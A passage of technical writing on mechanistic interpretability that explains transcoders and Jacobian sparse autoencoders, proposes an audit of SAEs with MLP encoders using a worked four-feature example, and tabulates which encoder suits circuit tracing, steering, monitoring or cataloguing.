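Transcoders tie the latents more closely to what the model computes. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as a standard SAE, but receives the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained them with the loss

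‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction. A property that is present in the activation but has no bearing on the layer's output can't reduce this loss. The result is a wide, sparse substitute for the layer, in which every latent is one linear reading and a ReLU.

This solves a problem with tracing circuits through SAE latents, which is that any path through an MLP layer has a strength that varies with the input. If transcoders replace the MLP layers, the contribution of latent i to a latent j in a later layer, along the direct path, is

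zᵢ (dᵢ·wⱼ)

where wⱼ is the reading direction of latent j. Only zᵢ depends on the input. The same calculation with the model's token embeddings shows which words activate a latent directly. For one latent in GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "owsky" and "kowski", so it appears to detect Polish surnames. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents. Researchers have since traced circuits this way in other kinds of model, as *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) does for a model of cell data.

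The main weakness is that the circuit describes the substitute, which only approximates the layer. Gated MLP layers add another mismatch, because a gated neuron can detect feature four by multiplying two readings. No single latent in a ReLU transcoder can do this, so the transcoder would have to approximate the neuron's output with several latents.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the original MLP layer and trained one SAE on its input and another on its output. For a code s from the first SAE, the second SAE's code is

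e(MLP(D₁s))

where D₁ is the first dictionary and e the second encoder. The Jacobian of this map lists how strongly each output latent responds to a small change in each input latent. With 32 latents active on each side, at most 1,024 of its entries can be non-zero for a given token. The loss penalizes their total size, so that each output latent comes to depend on only a few input latents.

Training such a pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one standard SAE. The connections became much sparser, while reconstruction, added loss and interpretability scores stayed close to those of standard SAEs. A Jacobian describes only small changes, but here it predicted larger ones too. When Farnik and colleagues lowered an input latent by 1, the output latent changed by almost exactly the predicted amount in 97.7% of pairs. The connections were also much sparser in trained models than in copies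 with random weights, which interpretability scores often fail to distinguish. So far the method covers only a single MLP layer of the older, ungated type.

The formula starts from the first SAE's code, so it doesn't include that SAE's encoder. That encoder could therefore be an MLP without making the Jacobian harder to compute. An MLP encoder in the second SAE would add another nonlinear step to the map and slow the calculation.

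### An audit for MLP encoders

With an ordinary MLP encoder, a researcher can still measure how many of its latents a simpler reader could reproduce. The audit proposed below assumes a trained SAE with an MLP encoder and a linear decoder.

1. For each latent, fit an affine reader to the latent's values, and a one-threshold reader to whether the latent is active.
2. Report the share of latents that each reader recovers on held-out text, to a stated accuracy.
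3. Report the same shares on recombined inputs, in which latents that were never active together in training are active together.
4. For the latents that neither reader recovers, intervene on the model to find out whether later layers respond to them.

Fitting the readers takes little compute. All the affine readers use the same inputs, so one matrix inversion serves every latent, and the threshold readers are together equivalent to a single-layer encoder trained to reproduce the MLP's active set. Rare latents need the most text. A latent that fires on 0.24% of tokens, the average in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, fires about 24,000 times in 10 million tokens, which is more than enough to fit the 769 parameters of a GPT-2 Small reader.

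In the four-feature example, suppose each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, always with a weight of 1, and the MLP encoder is exact. The recombined inputs are the six possible pairs of features, in equal numbers.

| Latent | Affine R², held-out | Affine R², pairs | Threshold F1, held-out | Threshold F1, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features one, two and three | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
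| Feature four | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.995 | 0.86 |

The threshold reader for feature four fires when x₂ + x₃ exceeds 1.08. It is right on every allowed input except e₂ + e₃, which is rare in the held-out data. If the required F1 is 0.95, the threshold readers recover all four latents on held-out inputs but only three on recombined ones, so an audit that used only ordinary text would have missed the failure on e₂ + e₃.

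The intervention then concentrates on e₂ + e₃, where the reader detects feature four and the encoder doesn't. As in the false-alarm test described earlier, subtracting a little of d₄ weakens the response of a neuron that, like the reader, falsely detects feature four, but it doesn't weaken the response of a circuit that computes the smallest coordinate.

A real SAE may have thousands of such latents, so it would help to run a quicker test first. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) sets the latents with the largest values to zero and measures how much this increases the KL divergence of the model's output from the original. In the audit, researchers could do the same to the latents that both readers missed, and to recoverable latents with contributions of similar size. If removing the missed latents changed the output much less than removing the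 recoverable ones, the encoder's extra depth would have mostly produced latents that the model hardly uses.

In step 3, the MLP encoder may itself be wrong on new combinations, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues' deeper encoder was. A researcher can create inputs with a known answer by adding dictionary directions to real activations, but should also test on real text where the rare combination occurs.

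If a threshold reader recovers nearly all latents even on recombined inputs, a single-layer encoder can replace the MLP with little loss. If it recovers only a few, most latents need the MLP's extra depth to be detected, and the interventions show whether the model uses those latents.

### Choosing an encoder for a purpose

Tracing circuits requires fixed connection strengths between latents. Only encoders with a single linear map and a fixed cutoff provide these, so they are the natural choice even if they miss some features. Steering uses only a latent's dictionary direction, so the encoder affects steering only by shaping the dictionary during training.

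A monitor can use information that the model does not use, but it has to work on unusual inputs, where learned encoders of any depth may fail. If labeled examples exist, a linear probe is a strong alternative. For cataloguing what an activation contains, the goal is the best sparse code, so it makes sense to use as much computation as is available. The catalogue should still record which entries a simple reader can recover.

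| Purpose | What a latent must satisfy | Encoder to start with | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing circuits | Threshold reading and predicted effect | Transcoder, or single-layer ReLU encoder | Added loss with the substitute in place, and ablation of the traced path |
| Steering | Predicted effect | Any encoder with a linear decoder, preferably with a loss on the output and later layers | Comparison with steering along similar directions |
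| Monitoring | Reliable detection, whether or not the model uses the feature | Iterative inference or an MLP encoder, alongside a linear probe | Accuracy on recombined inputs |
| Cataloguing what is stored | A sparse code that is accurate and stable between training runs | Iterative inference or an MLP encoder, with a linear decoder | Overlap between runs, and the share of latents that simple readers recover |
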